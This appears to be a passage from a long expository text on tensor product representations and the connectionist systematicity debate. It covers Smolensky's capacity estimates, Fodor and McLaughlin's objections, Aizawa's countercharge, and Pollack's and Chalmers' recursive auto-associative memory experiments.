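| 10 | 2,047 | 20,470 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 20,971,510 |

Legendre and colleagues remarked that exact representation of deeply embedded structure "does not come cheap". Most of the units this requires go unused in any particular sentence. Sentences like those in "The House That Jack Built" get deeper with every added clause, but they fill only a few of the new positions. A list of symbols, by contrast, needs one more role for each additional symbol.

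If each role has only one active unit, a computer can avoid storing most of the tensor product. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) describes a method that stores only the filled positions, with an integer in place of each role vector. Memory then grows in proportion to the number of filled positions, as in an ordinary symbolic program. But a physical network would still need units for every position that might be filled, and the method does not work with distributed roles, in which every unit may be active.

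Researchers later developed codes that stay the same size however large the structure is, but the structure can no longer be recovered exactly. We can also keep the tensor product at a fixed size, again losing exact recovery, by using more roles than there are role units.

### Graceful saturation

Smolensky wanted a code that would deteriorate gradually as structures grew, a property he called graceful saturation. A code saturates if, once structures are large enough, some of them share the same pattern. It saturates gracefully if the pattern also continues to depend on every filler, however many there are. A network with seven separate pools, one for each letter position, does not saturate gracefully because changing the eighth letter doesn't change the pattern.

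Smolensky proved that tensor products can pass. Suppose we want to represent strings of any length with N role units. We give each position a random role vector of length 1 and read out fillers by self-addressing unbinding. Each wrong filler then has a weight of cos θ, where θ is the angle between its role vector and the role vector of the position we are reading. We need the average size of this weight.

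Take one role vector as the north pole of a sphere in N dimensions. The points at angle θ from it form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, like a circle of latitude on a globe. The proportion of random vectors near that angle is therefore proportional to sin^(N−2) θ, and the average size of cos θ is

E = ∫ sin^(N−2) θ cos θ dθ / ∫ sin^(N−2) θ dθ

with both integrals running from 0 to π/2. The top integral is 1/(N − 1). For the bottom one, write I_m for the integral of sin^m θ over the same range. A standard result says that I_m × I_(m−1) = π/(2m). If N is large, I_(N−1) and I_(N−2) are almost equal, so each is close to the square root of their product, √(π/(2(N − 1))). Dividing gives

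E ≈ √(2/(π(N − 1)))

With N = 101, this is √(2/(100π)), or about 0.08. Each wrong filler contributes about 8% of its own strength.

A structure with n bindings has n − 1 wrong fillers. In the worst case all their errors push in the same direction, and the total is (n − 1)E. This equals the strength of the correct filler when

n = 1 + √(π(N − 1)/2)

which is about 13 bindings for N = 101. The number grows with the square root of N, so we need about four times as many role units to double it.

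Smolensky called this estimate "very conservative" because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The squares of the N coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so cos² θ averages 1/N. If all the fillers are patterns of the same length, the typical total error is √((n − 1)/N) times the strength of the correct filler. With N = 101, this ratio is about 0.34 at 13 bindings and reaches 1 at 102 bindings.

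Exact unbinding gives no error for up to 101 bindings, because 101 random vectors in 101 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. But close to that limit, some of the vectors are nearly weighted sums of the others, so unbinding greatly amplifies any noise.

With random roles, a network with ten filler units and 101 role units needs 1,010 binding units to represent trees of depth 10, compared with 20,470 for the exact code. A tree with 13 leaves would have the same typical error of 0.34. The network could still read individual symbols approximately, but the exact tree operations no longer work. For example, a matrix that takes the right branch of every tree must map the vector for each path beginning with R to the vector for the same path without that R. If a weighted sum of the original vectors is zero, the same weighted sum of the shortened paths' vectors must also be zero,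 and random role vectors generally don't satisfy this.

Miyata and colleagues suggested another compromise, in which accuracy declines with depth. They would let the padding vector overlap slightly with the vectors for left and right, then compress the whole code into fewer units. They expected this to give a "soft depth limit" but were still working on it.

### Four strings that a linear memory cannot treat separately

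A network often has to associate each structure with something else, such as a sentence with its meaning. The simplest memory for this is one layer of weights trained by the Hebbian rule. Smolensky showed that such a memory confuses two structures to the extent that they have the same fillers in the same roles. Suppose the network learns outputs for *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*. Suppose also that the patterns for the symbols have equal length and are at right angles to one another, and that the same is true of the patterns for the two positions. When we present *ax*, the memory returns the output for *ax* plus half the output for *bx* and half the output for *ay*, since each shares one of its two bindings with *ax*. The output for *by* contributes nothing because *by* shares no binding with *ax*.

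The Widrow-Hoff rule removes this kind of interference if the input patterns are linearly independent. But the patterns for these four strings never are. With positional roles r₁ and r₂,

ax + by = (a + b) ⊗ r₁ + (x + y) ⊗ r₂ = bx + ay

The equation holds whatever patterns we choose for the symbols and positions. It depends only on the four strings sharing their bindings in this way and on the network adding the bindings together. Any linear memory W must therefore satisfy

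W(by) = W(bx) + W(ay) − W(ax)

Once the memory has learned outputs for three of the strings, its output for the fourth is fixed. If it gives 0 for *ax* and 1 for both *bx* and *ay*, it has to give 2 for *by*. Training can't make it give 0 for *by* without making one of the other outputs wrong. Smolensky also proved that if the fillers and roles are independent and no combination of the structures cancels out in this way, the Widrow-Hoff rule can store any outputs for them.

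This is useful when the correct output is itself a combination of separate contributions from each position. Suppose the task is to reverse a string. A linear memory that has learned to turn *ax* into *xa*, *bx* into *xb* and *ay* into *ya* gives, for *by*,

(x ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂) + (y ⊗ r₁ + a ⊗ r₂) − (x ⊗ r₁ + a ⊗ r₂) = y ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂

which is *yb*, the correct answer, though the memory has never had *by* as an input. The saving grows with the alphabet. There are 26 × 26 = 676 two-letter strings, but their codes span only 26 + 26 − 1 = 51 dimensions, so 51 well-chosen examples determine the output for all the others.

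The same fact prevents a linear memory from learning exceptions. Suppose the four strings are "moved the ball", "kicked the ball", "moved the bucket" and "kicked the bucket". If the memory maps the first three to their literal meanings, it must do the same for "kicked the bucket", so it cannot learn that the phrase means "died".

To store the idiom, a network needs something that responds to the combination of "kicked" and "bucket". Smolensky expected that networks would often need hidden units for this. Another way is to code each pair as the tensor product of its two symbols, so that *by* becomes b ⊗ y. If the symbols' patterns are linearly independent, the codes for the four strings are too, and the memory can learn any output for each string, but it has to be trained on all four. If the patterns are orthogonal and the weights start at zero, a memory trained only on *ax*, *bx* and *ay*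 gives no output for *by*.

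## The dispute over whether tensor products explain systematicity, from 1990

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products do not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They did not dispute that a network could bind John to a role, add other bindings on the same units and get John back. But they argued that the parts of a tensor product representation cannot cause anything, and that nothing guarantees that a network able to represent one of the two thoughts about John and Mary can represent the other.

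### Can a part have effects if it is not there?

Fodor and McLaughlin required a classical constituent to occur whenever the whole expression does. The symbol for John is therefore physically present in a classical system's representation of "John loves Mary", so a process in the system can respond to it.

Smolensky's constituents do not meet this condition. In the small network where John is (1, 0, 1), the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0.6, 0.8), the pattern for John as agent has the rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The pattern for "John loves Mary" has the rows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8). The first unit in the third row has an activity of 1 in John's binding but 1.6 in the sentence, so the network never produces the binding's pattern while it represents the sentence. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the binding is only imaginary and cannot have effects, so no process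 can be sensitive to it.

Aydede reports that they were willing to say such a vector has constituents "in an extended sense". But they accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure. For example, a file number can stand for a sentence with a subject and a verb, but the number itself has no subject or verb.

Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the parts are absent from the whole, but it does not follow that processes cannot be sensitive to them. Suppose a machine codes A as 1 and B as 3, and codes the conjunction of x and y as 2^x × 3^y. The code for A&B is then 2 × 27 = 54, and the numeral "54" contains neither a 1 nor a 3. The machine can still infer A by counting how many times 2 divides 54, and B by counting how many times 3 does. This works for every conjunction, including conjunctions of conjunctions, because a whole number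 has only one factorisation into primes.

Aydede concluded that Fodor and McLaughlin's claim had to be an empirical one about what physical systems can do, not a truth of logic. He found no argument for it beyond the question of how else a process could respond to structure. He left open whether any existing network had disproved the claim.

Whether the parts are present can also depend on a detail that does not affect what the network can compute. If each role has a single active unit, the code amounts to separate agent and patient pools, and John's pattern is physically present in one of them. A fixed set of weights converts this code into the distributed one and back, so a layer of linear units can compute the same outputs from either. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the version with separate pools is classical. In that case, whether a mind has a language of thought would depend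 on which patterns its role units use, even if this had no effect on its behaviour.

Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, argued that the parts do have effects, but earlier in the process. A network builds the pattern for a sentence from the patterns for its words. John's pattern therefore helps give the whole its mathematical properties, which later processes respond to. Because whatever causes a cause also causes its effects, John's pattern contributes to the outcome. Hadley added that a classical constituent may also have no effect until some algorithm has analysed the expression that contains it. He thought Smolensky had conceded too much by suggesting that the two architectures might differ in whether constituents have effects. His argument works for a network that has just assembled its thought from parts, but it is less clear whether it works for a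 thought that the network produced whole, with no separate patterns for the words at any stage.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique division into parts. The six numbers for "John loves Mary" are also equal to

(1, 0.6, 1.6) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 0.8, 0.8) ⊗ (0, 1)

so they could equally represent two unfamiliar fillers in a different pair of roles. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that symbols have the same problem. We could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system avoids this because its designer, or evolution, built it to cut at the spaces or at whatever plays their part in a mental language. Similarly, a network whose weights contain the unbinding vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) divides the six numbers into John and Mary. Guarini's reply is convincing for a network with known fillers and roles.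 If a network has learned its own code, someone first has to find out which division its weights use.

### Containing parts and recovering them

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1990), the philosopher Tim van Gelder clarified the disagreement by distinguishing two styles of compositionality. In the concatenative style, which is essential to classical systems, the whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. In the functional style, common in networks, the whole need not contain its parts, as long as general and reliable processes can produce the whole from the parts and recover the parts from the whole. The number code and most tensor product representations are compositional only in the functional sense. Van Gelder held that networks of this kind can explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought, and so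 escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, agreed that a code whose symbols have no parts is not a language of thought, but he doubted that a mind could rely on such a code alone. He imagined little people in the head who write English-like sentences on tiny blackboards. When the boards fill up, they store each sentence as an abbreviation with no parts, and they expand it again to draw an inference from it. These little people are still using a language of thought, and Lormand thought networks were in the same position. To plan breakfast with a stored belief that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar, a network would have to regenerate one symbol for the cup and another for its contents, and keep the two tied together. Lormand counted symbols tied together this way as a complex symbol with parts.

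A network does not always need to extract a sentence's constituents to process it. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky's network used one weight matrix to turn the code for a passive sentence into the code for its meaning, without first extracting the agent, verb or patient. David Chalmers trained a network to turn codes for active sentences directly into codes for passive ones.

Lormand's argument is stronger when a thought has to guide an action, such as reaching for the cup, because a tensor product network then has to produce the pattern for the cup alone. But the network can unbind one role at a time and leave the full code in place, so it never has to assemble the recovered patterns into a second, classical representation.

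### Is the architecture indifferent?

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that Smolensky's architecture fails to explain systematicity whether or not the parts are present. They accepted that he could probably wire a network so that it could represent aRb (the thought that a stands in the relation R to b) if and only if it could represent bRa (the reverse). But he could just as well replace bRa in that condition with an unrelated thought, zSq, or with *The Last of the Mohicans*. The architecture, they wrote, is "absolutely indifferent" among these options. In a classical system, anything that can represent aRb already has the symbols for a, R and b. Fodor and McLaughlin held that it is a law of nature that nobody can think aRb without being able to think bRa, and that only the classical picture explains this law.

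Hadley doubted that the supposed law of systematicity holds for belief, because someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree may be unable to believe that a tree sees Kim. He limited the claim to thinking and understanding, since anyone who understands "Kim sees a tree" can at least make enough sense of "a tree sees Kim" to realise that it is impossible.

Some philosophers think it is true by definition that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because we would not credit someone with the first thought if they could not have the second. If so, there might seem to be nothing for a theory of the mind to explain. Lormand answered by defining a "pseudothought" as a state exactly like a thought, except that someone could have it without being able to have the related ones. We never meet people who have only pseudothoughts, and that still needs an explanation.

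The charge of indifference is correct for networks in general. Guarini pointed out that "connectionist" means little more than having many simple parts working at once, so calling a network connectionist doesn't guarantee that it is systematic. The tensor product architecture is much more specific. Suppose a network has patterns for the fillers a, R and b and for their roles, and it represents a thought by multiplying each filler by its role and adding the products. If it can represent aRb, it can also represent bRa, because the procedure is the same whichever filler is in whichever role.

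If each filler and each role has its own unit, a designer can create a gap in systematicity by leaving out the single binding unit for Mary as agent. The network can then represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". This is much harder with distributed patterns. If no number in any pattern is zero, every binding uses every binding unit, so removing one unit slightly damages all the bindings without deleting any.

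Lormand made a similar point about distributed codes in general. Fodor and Pylyshyn had imagined each thought as its own group of units, so having one group didn't guarantee having another. If the thoughts are instead different patterns over the same units, a network that can have one thought already has the units it needs for the other. The remaining "programming problem" is to make sure that the network can produce both patterns. Lormand saw no reason to think this problem insoluble, and tensor multiplication is one solution.

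A classicist can still ask why a mind would have this architecture and not one of the countless unsystematic networks. Hadley replied that the same question arises for classical minds. A system that has the symbols for a, R and b can think bRa only if it also has algorithms that can put them in that order. Classicists assume such algorithms, so they should allow connectionists to assume suitable weights. Natural selection could have produced either the algorithms or the weights, and either would make systematicity equally necessary once in place.

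Some critics had offered evolution as a complete explanation of systematicity. Lormand thought this might work for an insect with only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. It cannot work for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from person to person, so evolution would have to supply a mechanism that generates them. Hadley's reply meets this objection because it appeals to evolution only to explain the mechanism.

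### Explanation without symbols as causes

Smolensky gave his main reply in a long 1995 paper, *Constituent Structure and Explanation in an Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic Cognitive Architecture*. He accepted that the symbols have no causal role separate from the network's activities and weights, but argued that the symbolic structure explains what the network computes. For example, the proof that a certain matrix extracts the right branch of every tree refers to fillers and roles throughout, though the network only multiplies and adds numbers.

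Explanations of this sort are familiar outside psychology. Nobody can arrange 13 tiles into a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column, because 13 is prime. That fact explains every failed attempt, even though it has no physical effect on the tiles.

Smolensky made the same charge against his critics, writing that the classical theory gets systematicity "by assuming it, not by deriving it from more fundamental principles". In his view, classicists describe a symbol system and note that such systems are systematic, but explain no further. Hadley, who otherwise sided with Smolensky, thought this unfair. He argued that programs that parse and generate sentences had shown what kind of algorithm classicists have in mind, and that only the details were missing.

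In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) described the proposal as the view that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees, and that the structure of the trees explains compositionality "acausally". He said this sounded "suspiciously like the offer of a free lunch" and concluded that there was nothing to it.

Fodor was right that Smolensky's explanation of systematicity would fail if it were only that vectors encode trees. We could give every sentence a random vector and keep a table that lists which vector goes with which tree. The vectors would then encode trees, but a mind that worked this way could understand some sentences without understanding closely related ones.

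The tensor product relates trees to vectors in a regular way, which the random code does not. Bindings that share a role have related patterns, whatever their fillers, and one set of weights can use this relation to process them all. This regularity is a property of the network's activity, and it supports predictions about sentences the network has never processed. The explanation assumes units that multiply, independent role patterns and a single set of fillers for all the roles. Fodor's complaint does not defeat this version, though one can ask whether its assumptions are better founded than the classicist's own.

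The two sides did not reach agreement. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge.

### Implementation or rival theory

Even if tensor products explain systematicity, a classicist can say that they do so by implementing a symbol system. Some of Smolensky's own wording is open to this reading. In a paper on grammar, Smolensky described symbolic computation as a "higher-level virtual machine" that suitably designed networks realise. Programmers use "virtual machine" for what a language such as Pascal provides on top of a computer's hardware.

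Guarini used a strict definition of implementation, under which a lower-level account implements a higher-level one if and only if the higher level gives a complete, precise and algorithmic account of how the system changes over time. Pascal passes this test because a program specifies everything that matters about what the computer will do next. Guarini argued that a tensor product network fails it. The network can recover the filler of a single role, but its representation of the whole does not contain the parts, so the causal processes that recover them do not correspond to those by which a classical system takes a sentence apart.

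Fodor and McLaughlin had answered that lower levels of description are always more precise, and that quantum mechanics does not make chemistry illegitimate. Guarini thought this missed a difference between classical systems and Smolensky's networks. On flawless hardware, a classical system would follow its symbolic description exactly. According to Smolensky, even if every unit in his kind of network worked perfectly, only the description of the individual units would be complete.

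The difference is smaller for some tensor product networks than Guarini suggested. When the roles are independent and the trees fit within the maximum depth, the symbolic description predicts every output of the tree operations exactly, and only the intermediate steps differ. The outputs start to differ from the symbolic description when roles overlap and the network reads them approximately, or when a structure has more bindings than the units can keep apart.

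Aydede thought both sides had misunderstood what a language of thought is. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined it by two conditions: mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and mental processes are sensitive to that syntax. Neither condition requires the parts of a representation to be physically inside the whole.

Aydede compared this with sentential logic, which needs an operation that forms the conjunction of any two sentences, and others for "not" and "or". Different inputs must give different results, and there must be an effective way to recover the inputs. Anything that satisfies these conditions is a notation for the logic, whether or not "A" appears inside the written form of "A&B". The number code above could serve for conjunctions. In the same way, he argued, a network that satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions has a language of thought, though of a new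 and possibly exciting kind. He did not call such a network an implementation in the programmer's sense, because the two conditions describe a family of architectures, not a single one that a network could implement.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what "language of thought" means. If representations in a language of thought must physically contain their parts, then discovering that the mind uses distributed tensor products would show that the language of thought hypothesis is false. Guarini accepted this, but noted that Fodor's broader view, that thinking involves relations to inner representations, could still be true. On Aydede's definition, the same discovery would support the language of thought hypothesis.

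The empirical part of the dispute concerns which description predicts what people do. Legendre and colleagues' network does in one multiplication most of what a symbolic program would do in a series of tree operations. If people took longer on sentences that require more symbolic steps, that would favour a step-by-step symbolic process. Errors are also evidence. Reading an overlapping role returns approximately a mixture of fillers, so a tensor product theory predicts more confusion between similar roles and in structures with more bindings. Neither kind of evidence would be decisive alone, since a classicist can posit parallel processors or a noisy memory. But the classicist would have to add these assumptions, while the network theory would predict the results from the way it encodes structure.

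### Aizawa's countercharge

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued, most fully in his 2003 book *The Systematicity Arguments*, that classical theories do not explain systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his main example. A Turing machine has the symbols "John", "Mary", "Jane", "loves", "hates" and "fears". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. We can write such a grammar as follows, with V for any verb:

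S → John V B

S → Mary V Jane

B → Mary, B → Jane

Every sentence has constituents, and each word means the same thing wherever it occurs. Yet the machine can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Compositional representations therefore do not guarantee systematicity.

A natural answer is that symbolic systems are systematic by default. A symbol system treats two names alike unless some rule distinguishes them, so a gap needs an extra distinction that someone has to justify. The systematic grammar is certainly more natural:

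S → N V N

N → John, N → Mary, N → Jane

But it is not shorter. If each choice of a word counts as a rule, both grammars have four rules besides those for the verbs. The systematic grammar yields 27 sentences, and Aizawa's yields nine.

A larger vocabulary does not change this. A grammar that puts half the names in a subject category and half in an object category has as many rules as the systematic one, but one more category. The appeal to defaults is therefore a preference for theories with fewer categories, which is reasonable, but connectionists can share it. By default, a tensor product network multiplies whatever pattern is on its filler units by whatever pattern is on its role units, so it too needs something extra to produce a gap in systematicity.

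Requiring the grammar to be recursive does not help either. As Eponon and colleagues explain, Aizawa granted that a recursive language produces some systematic relations. If a system can put "not" in front of any sentence, then whenever it can represent a thought, it can also represent its denial. But this does not guarantee that a system that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". For any finite set of sentences, there is a recursive grammar that generates some of them and leaves out others.

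Aizawa uses an example from astronomy to show what counts as an explanation. Ptolemy's basic theory, which puts the Earth at the centre, allows Mercury and Venus to appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. They never do, so Ptolemaic astronomers added the hypothesis that the two planets' motions are locked to the Sun's. In Copernicus's theory, the two planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear far from the Sun. According to Aizawa, a connectionist who says "assume a network with the right weights" is adding a hypothesis as the Ptolemaic astronomers did, and so is a classicist who says "assume a grammar without gaps".

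The analogy sets a high standard, and Copernicus's theory meets it only with an extra assumption. Putting the Sun at the centre doesn't imply that Venus orbits closer to it than the Earth does. But assuming that Venus does so helps explain other observations, such as the full set of phases it shows through a telescope. So an extra assumption is less objectionable if it also accounts for other facts.

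The assumption that each name belongs to a single category, available in every position, does fairly well by this measure. The same phrases can serve as subjects and objects, and they take the same adjectives and relative clauses in both positions. On Pinker's evidence, children do not go through a stage of treating subject phrases and object phrases as different kinds. We also need a single concept of John to infer "Bill envies someone who loves Mary" from "John loves Mary" and "Bill envies John". A tensor product theory makes the corresponding assumption when it uses one set of filler units for all roles, and the same facts support it. The two theories are therefore about equal on systematicity. The classical theory does less well than Fodor and McLaughlin claimed, but better than Aizawa suggested.

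### Phillips and Wilson's proposal

Steven Phillips and William Wilson accepted Aizawa's criticism of both theories. In *Categorial Compositionality* (2010), they looked for a theory that needed no extra assumption and turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the maps between them.

The simplest example is the product of two sets A and B, the set of all pairs with a first member from A and a second from B. Call the map that returns the first member p₁ and the map that returns the second p₂. The product has a universal property. For any set Z with a map f to A and a map g to B, there is exactly one map u from Z to the product such that

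p₁(u(z)) = f(z) and p₂(u(z)) = g(z)

for every z in Z. This map sends z to the pair (f(z), g(z)).

Suppose Z is a set of scenes in which one person loves another, f picks out the lover, and g picks out the loved one. The universal property says that exactly one map u from scenes to pairs agrees with both f and g. If the pair (Mary, John) is missing, a scene in which Mary loves John has no representation, so u does not exist and the collection of pairs lacks the universal property. Phillips and Wilson proposed that the mind's basic constructions have universal properties of this kind. An architecture built from such constructions cannot have Aizawa's gaps. They stated the theory in terms of adjunctions, a general relation between two structure-preserving maps, of which the product is one case.

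In a second paper, published in 2011, they identified another hidden assumption in the classical theory. A classical system may put the relation symbol before or after the names, but its processes must be designed for the order its representations use. If the two orders differ, the system will not behave systematically, and the classical theory does not require them to match.

Their proposal replaces a list of allowed grammars with a single mathematical condition, which is a gain. However, the condition doesn't determine the sets A and B. If A contains only John and B contains only Mary, their product has every pair it should have but lacks (Mary, John). To get both thoughts, we have to assume that lovers and loved ones come from the same set, an assumption that grammars and tensor products also needed.

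The 2011 paper also extends the theory to domains in which only some combinations occur, using a related construction, the pullback, that keeps only the pairs meeting a condition. This suits natural languages, in which some combinations are missing. But if the theory can describe both kinds of domain, it needs an independent reason to expect every combination in the case of John and Mary.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

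Eponon and colleagues apply Aizawa's argument to current AI. They compare chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and training on human feedback to Ptolemy's extra hypothesis. They argue that each technique corrects certain failures of neural networks, but the architecture still permits unsystematic behaviour as readily as systematic behaviour. They trace this to the psychology that inspired the methods. For instance, in their view, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward and punishment, neglects inner structure because behaviourism did.

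They support the argument with language models' failures on new combinations of familiar tasks, which they regard as a limit of the architecture that scale will not remove. This evidence goes out of date quickly, and by 2022 a prompting method had nearly solved SCAN, one of the tests they cite. But Aizawa's question of whether the architecture guarantees success would remain even if models solved every such test. In that sense, the charge of indifference fits a modern language model better than it fits Smolensky's networks, in which binding by multiplication is part of the design.

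Eponon and colleagues propose ReSynth, a design that separates reasoning, identity and memory into independent modules, and argue that systematic behaviour would follow from this structure. Separating the modules does not seem to be enough, because a reasoning module could run Aizawa's grammar and still be unable to represent Mary's loving John.

Eponon and colleagues also connect the issue to a recent exchange between the philosophers Queloz and Leuenberger. Queloz argued that truths about what we ought to do may not form a coherent whole, so a language model cannot rely on coherence to fill gaps in what it has learned about them. Eponon and colleagues treat this as a symptom of the architectural problem. But Queloz's argument is about whether truths fit together, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's is about which thoughts a thinker can have. Someone who can think that mercy outweighs justice can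 also think that justice outweighs mercy, whether or not the truths about mercy and justice fit together.

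## Compact and learned codes for structure, 1988 to 1995

With ten filler units, the exact tensor product code for trees of depth 10 takes 20,470 binding units, and the code for a tree is much longer than the code for a word. Geoffrey Hinton proposed avoiding both problems by compressing the vectors for a thing's parts into a single vector of the same length as each part. This vector, which he called a reduced description, can then serve as a part of something larger, and a system can expand it again to recover the details.

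A reduced description differs from a pointer, such as a file number, because its numbers depend in a regular way on the parts. A system can therefore find out something about the parts without expanding the description. But Tony Plate (1995) pointed out in *Holographic Reduced Representations* that Hinton had not proposed a concrete way to compress the parts into a description or expand it again. Jordan Pollack trained a network to do both, and Plate later found a formula that needs no learning.

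### Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory

Pollack's *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory* (1988) started from a standard task in which a network must reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer, so it has to learn a shorter code for each input. Pollack used an input of two vectors of K numbers each and a hidden layer of K units. The weights into the hidden layer compress the two vectors into one, and the weights out of it reconstruct the original two.

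Because the compressed vector has the same length as each of the originals, the network can compress it again with another vector. One of Pollack's trees was ((D (A N)) (V (P (D N)))), where the letters stand for determiner, adjective, noun, verb and preposition. This could be the structure of "the small boy ran up the street". The network compresses A with N, then compresses D with the result to get a code for "the small boy". Three more compressions give a code for "ran up the street", and a sixth joins the two phrases. To recover the sentence, we unpack the final vector into two, then unpack each of those, stopping whenever we reach a word.

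Pollack trained the network by back-propagation on all six steps and the steps for the other trees together. The training was unusual because most of the inputs were codes that the network itself produced, so they changed whenever the weights changed. He kept the learning rate low so that the codes would not shift too fast. He had no proof that training would converge, but he argued that it should do so from the bottom up. The codes for words are fixed, so the codes for pairs of words can settle, then the codes for phrases containing those pairs, and so on.

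Errors could also build up during unpacking, since each step starts from the slightly inaccurate result of the last one. Pollack therefore trained the network until it reproduced every number in a phrase's code to within 0.05, but allowed errors of up to 0.2 for words.

In Pollack's first experiment, a network with ten hidden units learned to encode and decode seven trees. The trees had no labels such as "noun phrase" or "sentence", but phrases of the same type ended up with similar codes. One hidden unit seemed to separate sentences from everything else. Pollack noticed one exception, a noun phrase of the form "the man in the car", whose code looked like that of a sentence. Like the sentences, this phrase never occurred inside a larger tree in the training set, so nothing in training required the network to code it differently.

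The network was much worse at trees outside its training set. Pollack tested this by compressing pairs of trees and checking whether the network could reconstruct both within tolerance. A companion paper, Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, reports that only 32 new trees passed. Some were sensible, such as a noun phrase with two prepositional phrases attached, but many were, in his word, "silly".

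Pollack gave one subsection of the first paper the heading "Compositionality is Settled" and the next "Systematicity is not Settled". He thought his codes met the demand for representations made from parts, but he conceded that they had not answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about systematicity. He hoped that better training sets, different units or larger networks would solve the problem, but allowed that the method might never become systematic.

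A much smaller network shows what the learned codes can look like. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, trained one to store the eight possible three-letter strings of A and B. It had one unit for the current letter and two hidden units for the string so far, so we can plot each code as a point on a graph. A straight line divides the graph. If h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the hidden units, the last letter comes back as B when

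h₂ < 1.78 h₁ − 0.801

and as A otherwise. The middle letter depends roughly on whether h₂ is above or below 0.30. The network had found a place for each piece of information, but it was a tight fit. It got the first letter wrong in BBB and BAB, and when Blank and colleagues changed the code for the empty string from (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 0), it learned only four of the eight strings. With a third hidden unit, the choice of code for the empty string no longer mattered.

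In principle, a vector of fixed length can hold a tree of any size if its numbers are precise enough. Pollack considered a network that compresses two numbers into one, which means mapping points in a square onto a line. As the network stores more points, the curve they lie on becomes more convoluted, until in the limit it fills the square. He noted that nearby points on such a curve are no longer similar in meaning, so the code loses one of the main advantages of distributed representation. In a footnote, he joked that the difference Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on between competence (what people know) and performance (what they manage in practice) might turn out to be a matter of rounding errors.

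### Turning active sentences into passive ones

If a single vector represents a whole sentence, a network can try to operate on the sentence in one step. Pollack tested this on a small scale. His first network compressed three vectors at a time into 16 numbers and could represent every sentence of the form "X loved Y", where X and Y could each be John, Mary, Pat or "man". He then trained a second network to infer "Y loved X" from "X loved Y", assuming that love is always returned. After training on 12 of the 16 sentences, the second network got the other four right.

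Chalmers did a larger experiment of the same kind, which he published in 1990 and summarised in his 1993 paper. His sentences were active ones such as "John loves Michael" and passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". With five names and five verbs, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sentences of each type. An active sentence was a single group of three words, and a passive one had three parts, two of which were themselves groups:

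[John loves Michael]

[Michael [is loved nil] [by John nil]]

Here "nil" fills an empty place. Chalmers gave each word a local code over 13 units. He trained a network of Pollack's type, with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, on all 250 sentences, and it learned to encode and decode every one.

He then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart. After training it on 75 pairs, he gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences and used the first network to decode its outputs. All 50 came out as the correct passive sentences. The reverse transformation also worked every time.

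Chalmers concluded that the network was responding to the structure of the sentences, because a network that had only memorised 75 pairs could not have handled the other 50. He thought this refuted Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process can be sensitive to constituents only if they are physically present. The network put John in the right place even though the 13 numbers for "John loves Michael" do not contain a separate pattern for John.

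Chalmers also thought the experiment escaped the charge that the network merely implemented a symbolic program. A network that recovered John, "loves" and Michael, rearranged them and compressed them again would be doing what a symbolic program does. He argued that a classical process always has to begin by taking an expression apart, whereas his network went directly from one whole to the other. A classicist could answer that the hidden layer might be finding the agent, verb and patient on the way, and the test scores alone do not rule this out. Even then, the network would be using overlapping patterns and a single pass of activity, which is far from the step-by-step procedure that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

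Fodor and McLaughlin charged that such an architecture is indifferent to systematicity. Chalmers called this a red herring, because a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. In his view, the right question is whether a system would still become systematic if it grew up in different conditions. To answer it, connectionists need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why normal development always produces that property. He thought they had done the first but not the second, because psychologists still understood development poorly.

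The experiment's main weakness is that the first network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the 50 used to test the second network were not new to the system as a whole. When Chalmers trained the first network on only a random sample of the sentences, it generalised to the rest to a limited extent, as *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* later reported. Being able to represent "John loves Michael" did not guarantee being able to represent "Michael loves John", as Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked that it should. The later paper attributed the problem to the codes Chalmers had chosen for the words, not the architecture, and reported that perfect generalisation was possible with his original material. *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations* addressed the same failure on new combinations by replacing Pollack's units with linear ones.

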